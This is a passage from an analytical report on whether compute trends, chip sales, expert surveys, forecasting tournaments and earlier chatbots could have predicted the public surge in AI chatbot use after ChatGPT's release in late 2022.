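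Chinchilla performed better than Gopher with about the same training compute. Training compute doesn't measure how efficiently a model uses its operations, so in 2022 this indicator understated how fast models were improving. Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size and therefore much cheaper to run, which matters to a company considering offering a free chatbot.

### The people who extrapolated

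The best evidence for compute as an indicator is that some people used it in 2020 and got a good deal right. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden related the benchmark scores of eight sizes of GPT-3 to each model's loss, then used scaling laws to project the scores and costs of larger models. He thought it more likely than not that models would come close to the maximum on those tests once training compute had grown by a factor of 100,000 to a million. He guessed that such a run would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion after five to ten years of cheaper chips and better methods.

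He expected models of that kind to be more than good enough for customer service, routine emails, scheduling, copy-editing, summarizing papers and helping with simple code. Two years later, people were asking ChatGPT to do much the same things. He also noted that developers could automate some of these tasks with models of the size they already had, if they put enough engineering into tuning them, which is more or less what OpenAI did.

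Finnveden was more cautious about uptake, and wrote that rolling out changes "could still take years". That was about right for companies but far off for individuals with a web browser. His method could not have corrected the error, because it plotted test scores against compute and did not measure uptake.

Forecasting from training compute has held up reasonably well. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested compute-based forecasts on past data and found average scores across many tests moderately predictable, and scores on single tasks less so. Other writers used the same trends, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who based a year-by-year scenario partly on them in 2021. People who took compute seriously were, as a group, less surprised by what ChatGPT could do than people who watched funding or adoption surveys. This comparison may be biased, because people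 tend to remember the forecasters who turned out right.

### "This trend is likely to break soon"

Some people who studied compute in 2022 did not expect it to keep growing. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a January report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated the cost of sustaining OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling. At Google's cloud prices, one petaflop-day cost about $450. Continuing the trend would have required a model of just over a million petaflop-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. By October 2022, a single training run would have cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion American fusion laboratory. By June 2026, it would have cost more than annual US GDP. Even if the price of compute halved every two years, that last date would move only to May 2027.

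CSET's *AI and Compute* describes two limits on the growth of training compute besides money. The first is chip supply. If the trend had continued, training one model by the end of 2025 would have required every AI chip in every data center for three years. The second is engineering difficulty. Large models no longer fit on one chip, so engineers must split them across hundreds of chips and prevent communication bottlenecks between the pieces.

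The arithmetic is sound, but it is an argument against a trend that had already ended. Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, yet their own figures show that GPT-3 used 3,600 petaflop-days when the trend called for 20,000. At slower growth the limits are much further off. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* later extrapolated actual spending and found that the largest run would reach 1% of US output in about 2032. (Tournament forecasters at the time were making their own guesses about the cost of the biggest runs.)

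Lohn and Musser defined a future "GPT-4" as a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 and estimated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop-days and cost about $200 million. OpenAI has not published the compute used for the actual GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 230,000 petaflop-days. That is 64 times GPT-3's compute in just under three years, a doubling about every five and a half months. The 3.4-month trend broke, as Lohn and Musser said, but compute still grew faster than Sevilla and colleagues had measured for the largest models.

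They suggested that GPT-4 was taking so long because OpenAI had turned from training bigger models to adapting GPT-3 for commercial products, and they expected this shift to continue across the industry. They were wrong about OpenAI's plans, since it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. But ChatGPT, the product that set off the surge, was a tuned version of a model from the previous generation, so the sceptics of scaling came closer to describing it than the extrapolators did.

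### An alarm that never switches off

Suppose that any year in which training compute at least doubles on trend is a signal that a surge will begin the next calendar year. Compute was growing about fourfold a year for ordinary systems and more than twofold for the largest models, so the signal was on every year from 2016 to 2021, and for ordinary systems it had been on since 2010. The only surge in that period began in 2022. Because the signal was also on in all the years that no surge followed, its likelihood ratio is exactly 1, which means it did not help predict when a surge would begin.

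A stricter threshold would have signaled the surge, but it can be chosen only with hindsight. PaLM was the first published model to pass 2 × 10²⁴ operations, in April 2022, and the surge began seven months later. Nobody had proposed that number in advance as the point at which the public would take an interest, and there was no theory to derive it from.

Training compute also does not reflect the change that users noticed most, which came from the human feedback that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. That step used so little compute that it falls well within the error of the estimates. As an indicator of capability, though, compute has an advantage over benchmark scores, because a forecaster can project it several years ahead and state the likely error.

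### What chip sales showed

Most spending on training compute goes to Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI training, so its quarterly sales are a financial indicator of compute growth. Its last results before ChatGPT would not have led anyone to expect a boom. On 16 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $5.9 billion, down 17% from a year earlier because sales of gaming chips had slumped. Data center revenue, which includes AI chips, was up 31% from a year earlier but only 1% from the previous quarter.

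Nvidia signalled the surge on 24 May 2023, when it forecast about $11 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in July. The forecast was more than 50% above analysts' average estimate of about $7.2 billion, and Nvidia's shares rose 24% the next day. Revenue for the quarter was $13.5 billion, so Nvidia's forecast had also been too low.

By late May 2023, ChatGPT had been out for nearly six months and its traffic figures had been widely reported, but analysts still had not worked out what this would mean for Nvidia's sales in the next quarter. The quarter Nvidia had just finished gave them little evidence, since data center revenue had grown by only 14% in a year. Investors reacted sooner than analysts, and Nvidia's share price had already roughly doubled since January. Even so, chip sales lagged public uptake by about half a year.

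Longer-range forecasts made at that time did worse. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) reviews the chip industry's predictions. One forecast from March 2023 was that the 40 to 60 large models companies were likely to build would add $10 billion to $15 billion to the AI chip market over one to two years. Another, from June 2023, put the whole market for AI computing chips at $125 billion in 2027. Nvidia's data center business took in $75.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026, though that includes networking equipment and complete systems as well as chips.

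According to Bajarin, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, the forecasters counted the models that companies would train and the chips needed to train them, but mistakenly left out inference, the computing a model uses each time it answers someone. Demand for inference depends on how many people use the models and how much, which data on training compute do not measure.

### Growth since, and whether it can last

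In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year, doubling roughly every five months. It expected AI companies to sustain that pace for another one to two years, but only by devoting a larger share of their compute to training. OpenAI's total stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If a company's largest training run grows fivefold a year while its stock grows 2.2-fold, the run's share of the stock must grow about 2.3-fold a year. A company that used 10% of its compute on its largest run would need 23% a year later, 52% the year after, and more than all of it the year after that. Cheaper chips and longer runs would delay that limit somewhat.

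Epoch AI argues that growth in training compute will slow because larger clusters take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data center takes one to two years, and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait, which also delays investors who want to see a return from one step before paying for the next. On the trend at the time, a company would have had a trillion-dollar cluster of chips by about 2030, but with these delays included, Epoch AI's estimate was about 2035.

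The waiting times have exceptions. Elon Musk's company xAI built a data center for more than 100,000 chips in 122 days, a job that normally takes one to two years. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of the delay could be too large by a factor of two. Spending had not slowed by the summer of 2026. In Bajarin's model, seven large technology companies would invest $1.18 trillion in 2027, more than twice what a 2024 forecast had given for all the world's data centers. Supply was the tighter constraint. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, still said its capacity to package them was limiting its customers' growth.

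In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) moderated the 2022 position, expecting larger investments to bring further gains but with sharply diminishing returns. If Epoch AI is right about the delays, the next few years will test compute as an indicator during a slowdown, which was not possible before ChatGPT because compute had only risen.

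## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Funding, company surveys, benchmarks and compute each measure one thing, but a forecaster can weigh them together. Three large exercises collected such forecasts before ChatGPT's release, and participants in all three expected language models to improve much more slowly than they did. The organizers focused on what AI would be able to do, and their published questions do not cover how many people would use it.

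| Exercise | When people forecast | Who took part | Results public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest | August to September 2021 | Paid forecasters | 2021 |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 4 August 2022 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June to October 2022 | 169 superforecasters and experts | July 2023 |

Someone writing a forecast on 29 November 2022 could have read the first two but not the third. The tournament is still good evidence of what skilled forecasters believed a month before ChatGPT's launch.

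### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose research group had released the MATH benchmark, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best score any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. They gave a probability distribution for each date, and platforms like Hypermind typically pay by a rule under which people earn most, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe.

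Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) compares the first set of forecasts with what happened:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The two language-model results were above the contestants' 90% intervals, which means the contestants had given scores that high a chance of about 5% at most.

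The MATH error looked larger because Google happened to release the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. One day earlier, the published record was still 6.9%, so a forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The contestants correctly expected MATH scores to barely move for most of the year, but they wrongly treated a sudden jump as nearly impossible on a benchmark that researchers had hardly begun to work on. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that they could have used the precedent of LAMBADA, an earlier language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it.

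Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution a contestant could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he did not think it would have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast, with no limit on the shape of the distribution. The group gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, and Google reached that score in 2022.

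Steinhardt suspected that the typical AI researcher would have done even worse, though he had no recorded predictions from researchers to check this against. In 2021 he had been surprised that the contestants expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond any model.

### The dates AI researchers gave

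That same summer, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed a survey to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The group reused nearly all the questions from a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. Each respondent estimated when a few of 32 milestones would become feasible. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year, whether or not it chose to.

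In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared the median answers from both surveys with his and other judges' estimates of when AI reached the milestones. The table shows a selection of these comparisons.

| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code from a specification | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
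| Answer factual questions better than an expert who has the web | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 |
| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |

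The judges credited ChatGPT with five milestones: the four dated 2022 in this table, and learning to sort long lists of numbers. The researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT came out less than four months after the survey closed. By the time Alexander wrote, nine of the 32 milestones had been reached, and the researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance each of happening so early.

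Experts missed by only two years on the history essay. The full question required an essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, and it is debatable whether ChatGPT met that standard at first. One high-school teacher gave two of its history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. The case is stronger for GPT-4, which did fairly well even in college classes, according to *Language models surprised us*, a review of how forecasters had underestimated AI.

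The researchers' error was larger than the table suggests, because the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year. OpenAI already had GPT-3.5, and it finished training GPT-4 in August, as the survey closed. A leading laboratory could therefore have produced a good history essay within that time, so the correct answer in July 2022 was "now", but the median answer was 2025.

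Three of the nine milestones, including the poker and Python ones, had already been reached when the researchers answered. Some respondents may have doubted their own knowledge because they assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. Alexander tested this explanation by looking at the five milestones that ChatGPT reached, which were still open in the summer of 2022. The researchers gave similar dates for those, so confusion over old milestones can't explain the poor result. The order in which they expected milestones to be reached had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

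The 2016 survey had done far better. Alexander counted six milestones that came sooner than its respondents expected and six that came later, and the history essay milestone was reached in exactly the year they had predicted. He explains the decline with a version of Platt's Law, the joke that forecasters always place human-level AI about thirty years away. If researchers always call a moderately hard problem "about six years off", their answer could look right in 2016 and wrong in 2022. The median date moved three years later between the two surveys, halfway between the zero years expected of perfectly consistent forecasters and the six expected under Platt's Law.

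The survey did not signal the surge, and neither did researchers' general sense of momentum. AI Impacts also asked respondents whether progress in their own field had been faster in the first or second half of their time in it. In 2016, 67% said the second half, but in summer 2022, before ChatGPT's release, only 56% did.

### From 2060 to 2047

The most quoted result of these surveys is the predicted date of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 survey and its October 2023 repeat, which 2,778 researchers answered.

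Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. The team then averaged the curves and took the year at which the average reached 50%. Because this method averages probabilities, its result can differ from the average of respondents' own 50% dates. For example, if one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50% and the group's date is 2040, although neither researcher puts the chance at 50%.

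| Survey | 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 |
| Summer 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |

(AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059. Grace and colleagues trace the difference to small changes in their code and in how they cleaned the data.)

The 50% date moved by one year in the six years before the surge, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months between the last two surveys. The 10% date was four years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 survey, so anyone using the survey as an indicator in autumn 2022 would have concluded that advanced AI was, if anything, slightly further away than before.

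A change in who answered does not explain the 2023 jump. Grace and colleagues had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but the date given by researchers from the new venues differed from the others' by only about a quarter of a year. Among respondents who received the question in a form that allowed a direct test, the shift was about twelve and a half years, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The researchers were probably reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which would make the survey a lagging indicator.

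Question wording affected the forecasts as much as the surge did. In 2023, half the respondents named the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their date for a 50% chance was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their date for a 50% chance was 34 years away. The team also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event as being able to do every task. The 2022 respondents put that at 2164, more than a century after their date for every task, and the 2023 respondents put it at 2116.

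Forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. The thirteen-year shift in the distant forecast therefore probably reflects the general mood more than any detailed model of how AI will develop.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the third exercise to find out whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other about threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Participants gave initial forecasts around July 2022, debated them in stages for four months and stopped updating on 31 October. The organizers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

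Most accounts list 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants, but *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a series of posts about the findings, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The discrepancy does not affect the groups' average forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, four of them about AI performance. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025).

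| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every line, by a factor of two to four, but they too thought each result less likely than not. General forecasting skill evidently did not make up for not knowing the field. The superforecasters did worse partly because they had not kept up with the news. In July 2022, their initial forecast gave a 5% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed 55%. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) points out that Minerva had just reached 50.3%. The superforecasters raised their forecast in the final stage.

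Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that facilities would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50 respectively. Someone who read the AI forecasts in 2022 therefore had no general rule, such as "technology forecasts are too low", for correcting them.

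The 2022 participants were just as doubtful about advanced AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters saw an even chance of advanced AI by 2060. AI researchers gave the same date that summer for high-level machine intelligence, though the definitions differ. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, and the tournament's experts gave 9%.

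### The price of a training run

The tournament also included a question about the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2030. The two groups' median answers were between about $100 million and $180 million.

Some arithmetic with figures available at the time shows how low that was. At Lohn and Musser's cloud price of about $450 per petaflop-day, PaLM's 29,000 petaflop-days would have cost:

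29,000 × $450 ≈ $13 million

Reaching $100 million to $180 million by 2030 would have required spending to grow by only 30% to 40% a year. On Sevilla and colleagues' trend for the largest models, the slowest of the recent ones, compute doubled about every ten months. If the price of compute also halved every two years, spending would grow about 1.64-fold a year, and after eight years:

$13 million × 1.64⁸ ≈ $0.7 billion

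That is about four times the upper forecast, on cautious assumptions. OpenAI had already used an estimated 230,000 petaflop-days on GPT-4, which would have cost roughly $100 million at the same cloud price. OpenAI will have paid less than the retail rate, and participants could not have known the figure, but by this measure OpenAI had nearly reached the lower forecast for 2030 two months before they submitted it.

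Participants who argued for low numbers wrote that training costs had held steady at around $10 million for several years, that large companies were cutting costs, and that cheaper chips and better methods would offset the growth in models. The first point was defensible based on published models. The others resemble Lohn and Musser's case that the trend would soon break, and share its weakness.

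Discussion made the experts' forecast of yearly growth in spending worse. They began well above the superforecasters and lowered their forecast after hearing the arguments, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the result with Epoch AI's model of future AI development, which extrapolates past growth in spending. The tournament's 90% interval for this growth lies entirely outside Epoch AI's 80% interval.

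### Questions about use

The 2023 survey included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" for estimating when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The same sentence appeared in the 2022 questionnaire, before the surge. For the milestones, respondents similarly had to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to build the system.

A few milestones came close to addressing public demand, such as a song good enough to reach the American Top 40, a novel good enough for the New York Times best-seller list, and a phone-banking system that annoyed customers no more than a human operator would. But these all concern the quality of the product, so a system could pass every one without anybody using it.

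The surveys did contain an indirect forecast of uptake, because people can't use a product before it can be built. Researchers who thought no laboratory could beat an expert at open-ended factual questions before 2027 were implying that the public would not have such a product before then either. That forecast was wrong about capability, and it gave no indication of whether a good chatbot would reach a million users or a hundred million.

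In the persuasion tournament, the AI questions that the Forecasting Research Institute describes concern benchmarks, training costs and the arrival of advanced AI. The two closest to measuring adoption are due for scoring in 2030 and cover the whole economy. One is about the share of American GDP from software and information services, and the other is about how many people in rich countries are in the labor force. Neither would have shown the effect of a free chatbot in its first year. The Hypermind contest covered four benchmarks and the use of compute by countries and organizations.

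Anyone can propose a question on public forecasting sites, so somebody may have posted one about chatbot users, but if so, it did not become prominent. The two most popular AI questions on Metaculus, a site where thousands of people forecast and earn points for accuracy, are about when the first general AI system will arrive. Alexander's example of an ordinary AI question there is whether Google or DeepMind would release an API for a large language model by April. That question is more closely related to the surge than an exam score is, but it concerns a company's product decisions rather than the public's response.

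The lack of questions about users is understandable. Steinhardt wanted to track research progress, AI Impacts was interested in human-level machines, and the tournament was about catastrophe. Benchmarks also make convenient questions, because anyone can check the score on the closing date. In 2021, no generative AI product had enough users to suggest a question about adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute, one of the organizers, has since filled the gap with an expert panel launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists adoption and social impact as the subject of the panel's third survey.

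### Forecasts that came close

Some people did foresee the improvement in models. On 17 July 2022, a little over two weeks after Minerva, Steinhardt published his own distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023. The actual MATH score, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, and the actual MMLU score, GPT-4's 86.4%, fell at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd's forecast that day was nearly the same and slightly more accurate.

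He had also written down his reasons, so we can check whether he was right by accident. For MATH, he had listed several likely sources of improvement, which he estimated would add about 14 points in total. The actual gain was 19 points, and most of the sources he listed contributed. He had overlooked that larger models usually train on more text as well, and that the next model to set a record might train on less mathematics than Minerva had. For MMLU, he expected most of the gain to come from larger models, and it did.

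Steinhardt's successful forecasts, which anyone could read before the cut-off date, show that by the summer of 2022 a well-informed person could forecast capability a year ahead. They are weaker evidence for expert forecasting in general, because they cover only two questions, as he said himself, and the Hypermind contestants did poorly on one of them despite having an extra month and access to his post. Anyone who wanted to rely on forecasters in 2022 therefore had to know which ones to trust. In July, the contestants' median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt thought anyone could reach by combining two existing models.

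In a comment on Steinhardt's second post, one participant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament described sitting out the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. An honest forecasting contest excludes such knowledge, so a crowd forecast can understate the progress that people inside the laboratories already know about.

On the tournament's 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Superforecasters and experts had nearly identical overall accuracy, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

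This result is of limited use for understanding the surge. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that did not happen, such as the use of weapons, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts "no change" scores well on such questions, just as an indicator that never signals a surge is correct in most years. On 29 November 2022, the rule would have predicted no chatbot surge. Trend extrapolation worked fairly well for MMLU but not for MATH. It also needs a series of past values, and nobody in these exercises had collected one for the number of chatbot users.

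The 2016 survey's record gives some support to the experts, but less than Alexander's first reading implied. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* calculates a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so 0.21 is only a modest improvement. The experts had expected 9 milestones to be reached by the time of that analysis, and 10 had been, so they judged the overall pace well even though they were poor at predicting which milestones would come first. Forecasts of benchmark scores have improved since. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on one hard mathematics test, where the actual result was 40.7%.

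One forecast moved in the right direction just before the surge. The easier of the two popular Metaculus questions was about when a system would be able to pass a college entrance exam, play video games and hold a convincing conversation. In 2020, after GPT-3, the crowd's forecast fell from 2055 to 2033. The date then slipped by about 15 years, but around April 2022 it fell sharply again, to earlier than 2033. Commenters mostly attributed the second drop to PaLM, which had shown that scaling laws still held for a much larger model.

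If a signal is a fall of ten years or more in the crowd's date within a few months, and a hit requires a surge within the following year, the question gave a false alarm in 2020, no signal in 2021 and a hit in 2022, seven months before the surge. With Laplace's correction, the hit rate is 2/3 and the false alarm rate is 1/2, for a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Three years of data are too few to give much confidence in that ratio. The signal was also not independent of the other indicators, because the forecasters were responding to the same PaLM results that appeared in the benchmark and compute figures. The crowd's date hardly moved after the release of ChatGPT or GPT-4, probably because neither showed much capability that these forecasters did not already expect.

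## Earlier chatbots, insiders and written scenarios

None of the forecasting exercises asked how many people would use a chatbot, though forecasters in 2022 could have looked up how many already did. The number was surprisingly large, and most of these users were in Asia.

### Companions

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, in China on 29 May 2014. People could add it to messaging apps such as WeChat, and within 72 hours they had added it to 1.5 million chat groups, according to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. The paper, by the Microsoft team behind the chatbot, gives these user counts:

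| Date | Active users |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | 2.9 million |
| July 2014 | 5 million |
| August 2015 | 20 million |
| August 2016 | 150 million |
| August 2017 | 500 million |
| July 2018 | 660 million |

XiaoIce's average session grew from 5 conversational turns in the first version to 23 in the fourth. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the team's own study.

The user counts need heavy discounting. Zhou and colleagues define active users as subscribed users, so someone who added XiaoIce in 2015 and never wrote to it again still counts. Another paper from January 2018, *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, gives "more than 100 million unique users", which is odd given that XiaoIce supposedly had 500 million five months earlier. Chen (2021) was still reporting 660 million in August 2021, of whom 150 million were in China, so either growth had stopped or nobody had updated the figure.

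Some time after Microsoft spun off XiaoIce in July 2020, the Shanghai news site Shine reported that the chatbot had 160 million monthly active users. That is more than ChatGPT had in January 2023, even by UBS's estimate. But XiaoIce was also the voice assistant on most Chinese-branded phones, so some of those users may have made only simple requests, such as asking about the weather.

People mostly wanted company from XiaoIce. Its chief executive told Chen that use peaked between 11pm and 1am. The American app Replika, which its founder built in 2017 after a friend's death, met the same need. It gained half a million users in April 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, according to Every. *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* (Taylor, 2022) reported about 7 million users by January 2022. Fourteen months later the company reported 2 million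 users, 250,000 of them paying, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). The two totals probably count different things, perhaps everyone who ever signed up and people who still used the app. The paying users are the firmest evidence of demand. At the annual price of $69.99, they would bring in about $17 million a year.

A forecaster could have learned from these products that millions of people would talk to a machine every night and that some would pay for it. But that had been true for years, and it was weak evidence of whether office workers and students would want a chatbot.

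### The tools of 2022

Use of newer generative AI products was growing quickly by the autumn of 2022. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, started in the spring with 200 invited artists, researchers and other testers. On 20 July, OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waitlist (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). OpenAI reported 1.5 million users at the end of September (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022) and 3 million on 3 November (*DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022).

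| Product | Date | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant | June 2022 | 1.2 million developers during a year's preview |
| GitHub Copilot | July 2022 | 400,000 subscribers |
| DALL-E 2 | September 2022 | 1.5 million users, 2 million images a day |
| DreamStudio, Stability AI's website for Stable Diffusion | October 2022 | 1.5 million users |
| Stable Diffusion, everywhere | October 2022 | 10 million users a day |
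| DALL-E 2 | November 2022 | 3 million users, 4 million images a day |

The last Stable Diffusion figure is the least reliable. It comes from Stability AI's chief executive, whom BNN Bloomberg quoted when the company raised money. Anyone could download the model and run it on their own computer, so nobody could count its users directly. Stability AI's own announcement gave smaller figures of more than 200,000 developers and "well over a million" registered users for DreamStudio.

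Copilot's numbers are also less impressive than they look. Silicon Republic's *GitHub's code-writing AI is now available for all developers* (2022) gives the preview total, and CIO Dive (2022) reported that Copilot gained 400,000 subscribers in the month or so after it went on sale at $10 a month. But GitHub offered a 60-day free trial and gave students free access, so few of those subscribers had yet paid.

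DALL-E 2 had the most informative growth. It doubled its users in about five weeks, and its daily images doubled too, at roughly 1.3 images per user on both dates. If many early users had tried it once and left, the number of images per user should have fallen. Extending the trend from 3 November to the end of January gives:

3 million × 2^(89 ÷ 36) ≈ 17 million users

The insiders' count for ChatGPT at about that time was 30 million, so the DALL-E projection is within a factor of two, though it was for a different OpenAI product. It has serious problems as a missed indicator. OpenAI had just abolished the waitlist, so part of the growth came from people who had been queuing. A doubling every five weeks cannot last, since it would have given DALL-E more than 3 billion users within a year. A forecaster would also have had to know that OpenAI was about to release a chatbot.

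These products are no more useful as the basis for a general forecasting rule than for a one-off projection. Suppose the signal is a year in which a chatbot or generative AI product with at least a million users doubles its user count, and the signal is correct if a surge starts within twelve months. XiaoIce gave this signal in 2015, 2016 and 2017, but no surge followed. DALL-E 2 gave it in 2022. If there were no other signals in the seven years from 2015 to 2021, Laplace's correction gives a hit rate of 2/3, a false alarm rate of 4/9 and a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Replika's growth during the pandemic probably adds a fourth false alarm, which lowers the ratio to 1.2. A defender of the rule could reply that XiaoIce's rise was itself a surge that Western forecasters did not notice.

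### Free chatbots that few people used

Meta put BlenderBot 3 online for American adults on 5 August 2022. It was free, ran in a browser, could search the internet and had about as many parameters as GPT-3. Within days, journalists got it to insult Mark Zuckerberg and repeat conspiracy theories. Meta counted about 70,000 conversations in that time, and public interest soon faded.

On 15 November Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers and other texts. Scientists quickly showed that it wrote fluent articles with invented facts and references, and Meta took down the public demo after three days. ChatGPT had the same fault, which OpenAI admitted in its launch post two weeks later. A forecaster who had seen the reaction to Galactica could reasonably have expected the public to treat the next chatbot the same way.

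Character.AI is harder to explain. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Google's unreleased chatbot LaMDA, opened its public test on 16 September, letting anyone talk to invented characters for free. Their Twitter announcement got about 380 likes in five months, according to Know Your Meme. Tong reported that the site had fewer than 10,000 visits a month at some point in the autumn and 65 million in January 2023.

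That January total is about a tenth of ChatGPT's. Similarweb judged Character.AI's growth impressive except in comparison with ChatGPT's. If the growth took four months, visits doubled about every ten days, much like ChatGPT's early user count. ChatGPT's publicity may have caused most of the growth, or the site may already have been spreading from a base too small for anyone to notice, and the public figures don't show which. A free and capable chatbot with a simple web page was available for eleven weeks before ChatGPT, and hardly anybody talked about it.

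### What OpenAI's staff expected

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's employees had used the model for months and could see how many people signed up for the company's other products. Judging by their later accounts, they still underestimated demand by a factor of ten or more.

The nearest thing to a recorded forecast is a betting pool among OpenAI staff on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an employee whose account appeared in The Atlantic and in a note by Willison (2023). ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. OpenAI's own DALL-E 2 had gained roughly 290,000 users a week between late September and early November, well above the highest guess. Perhaps the staff thought of the chatbot as a demonstration rather than a product, since the company called it a "low-key research preview". The pool is thin evidence because it rests on one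 anonymous account and because many employees did not even know about the launch.

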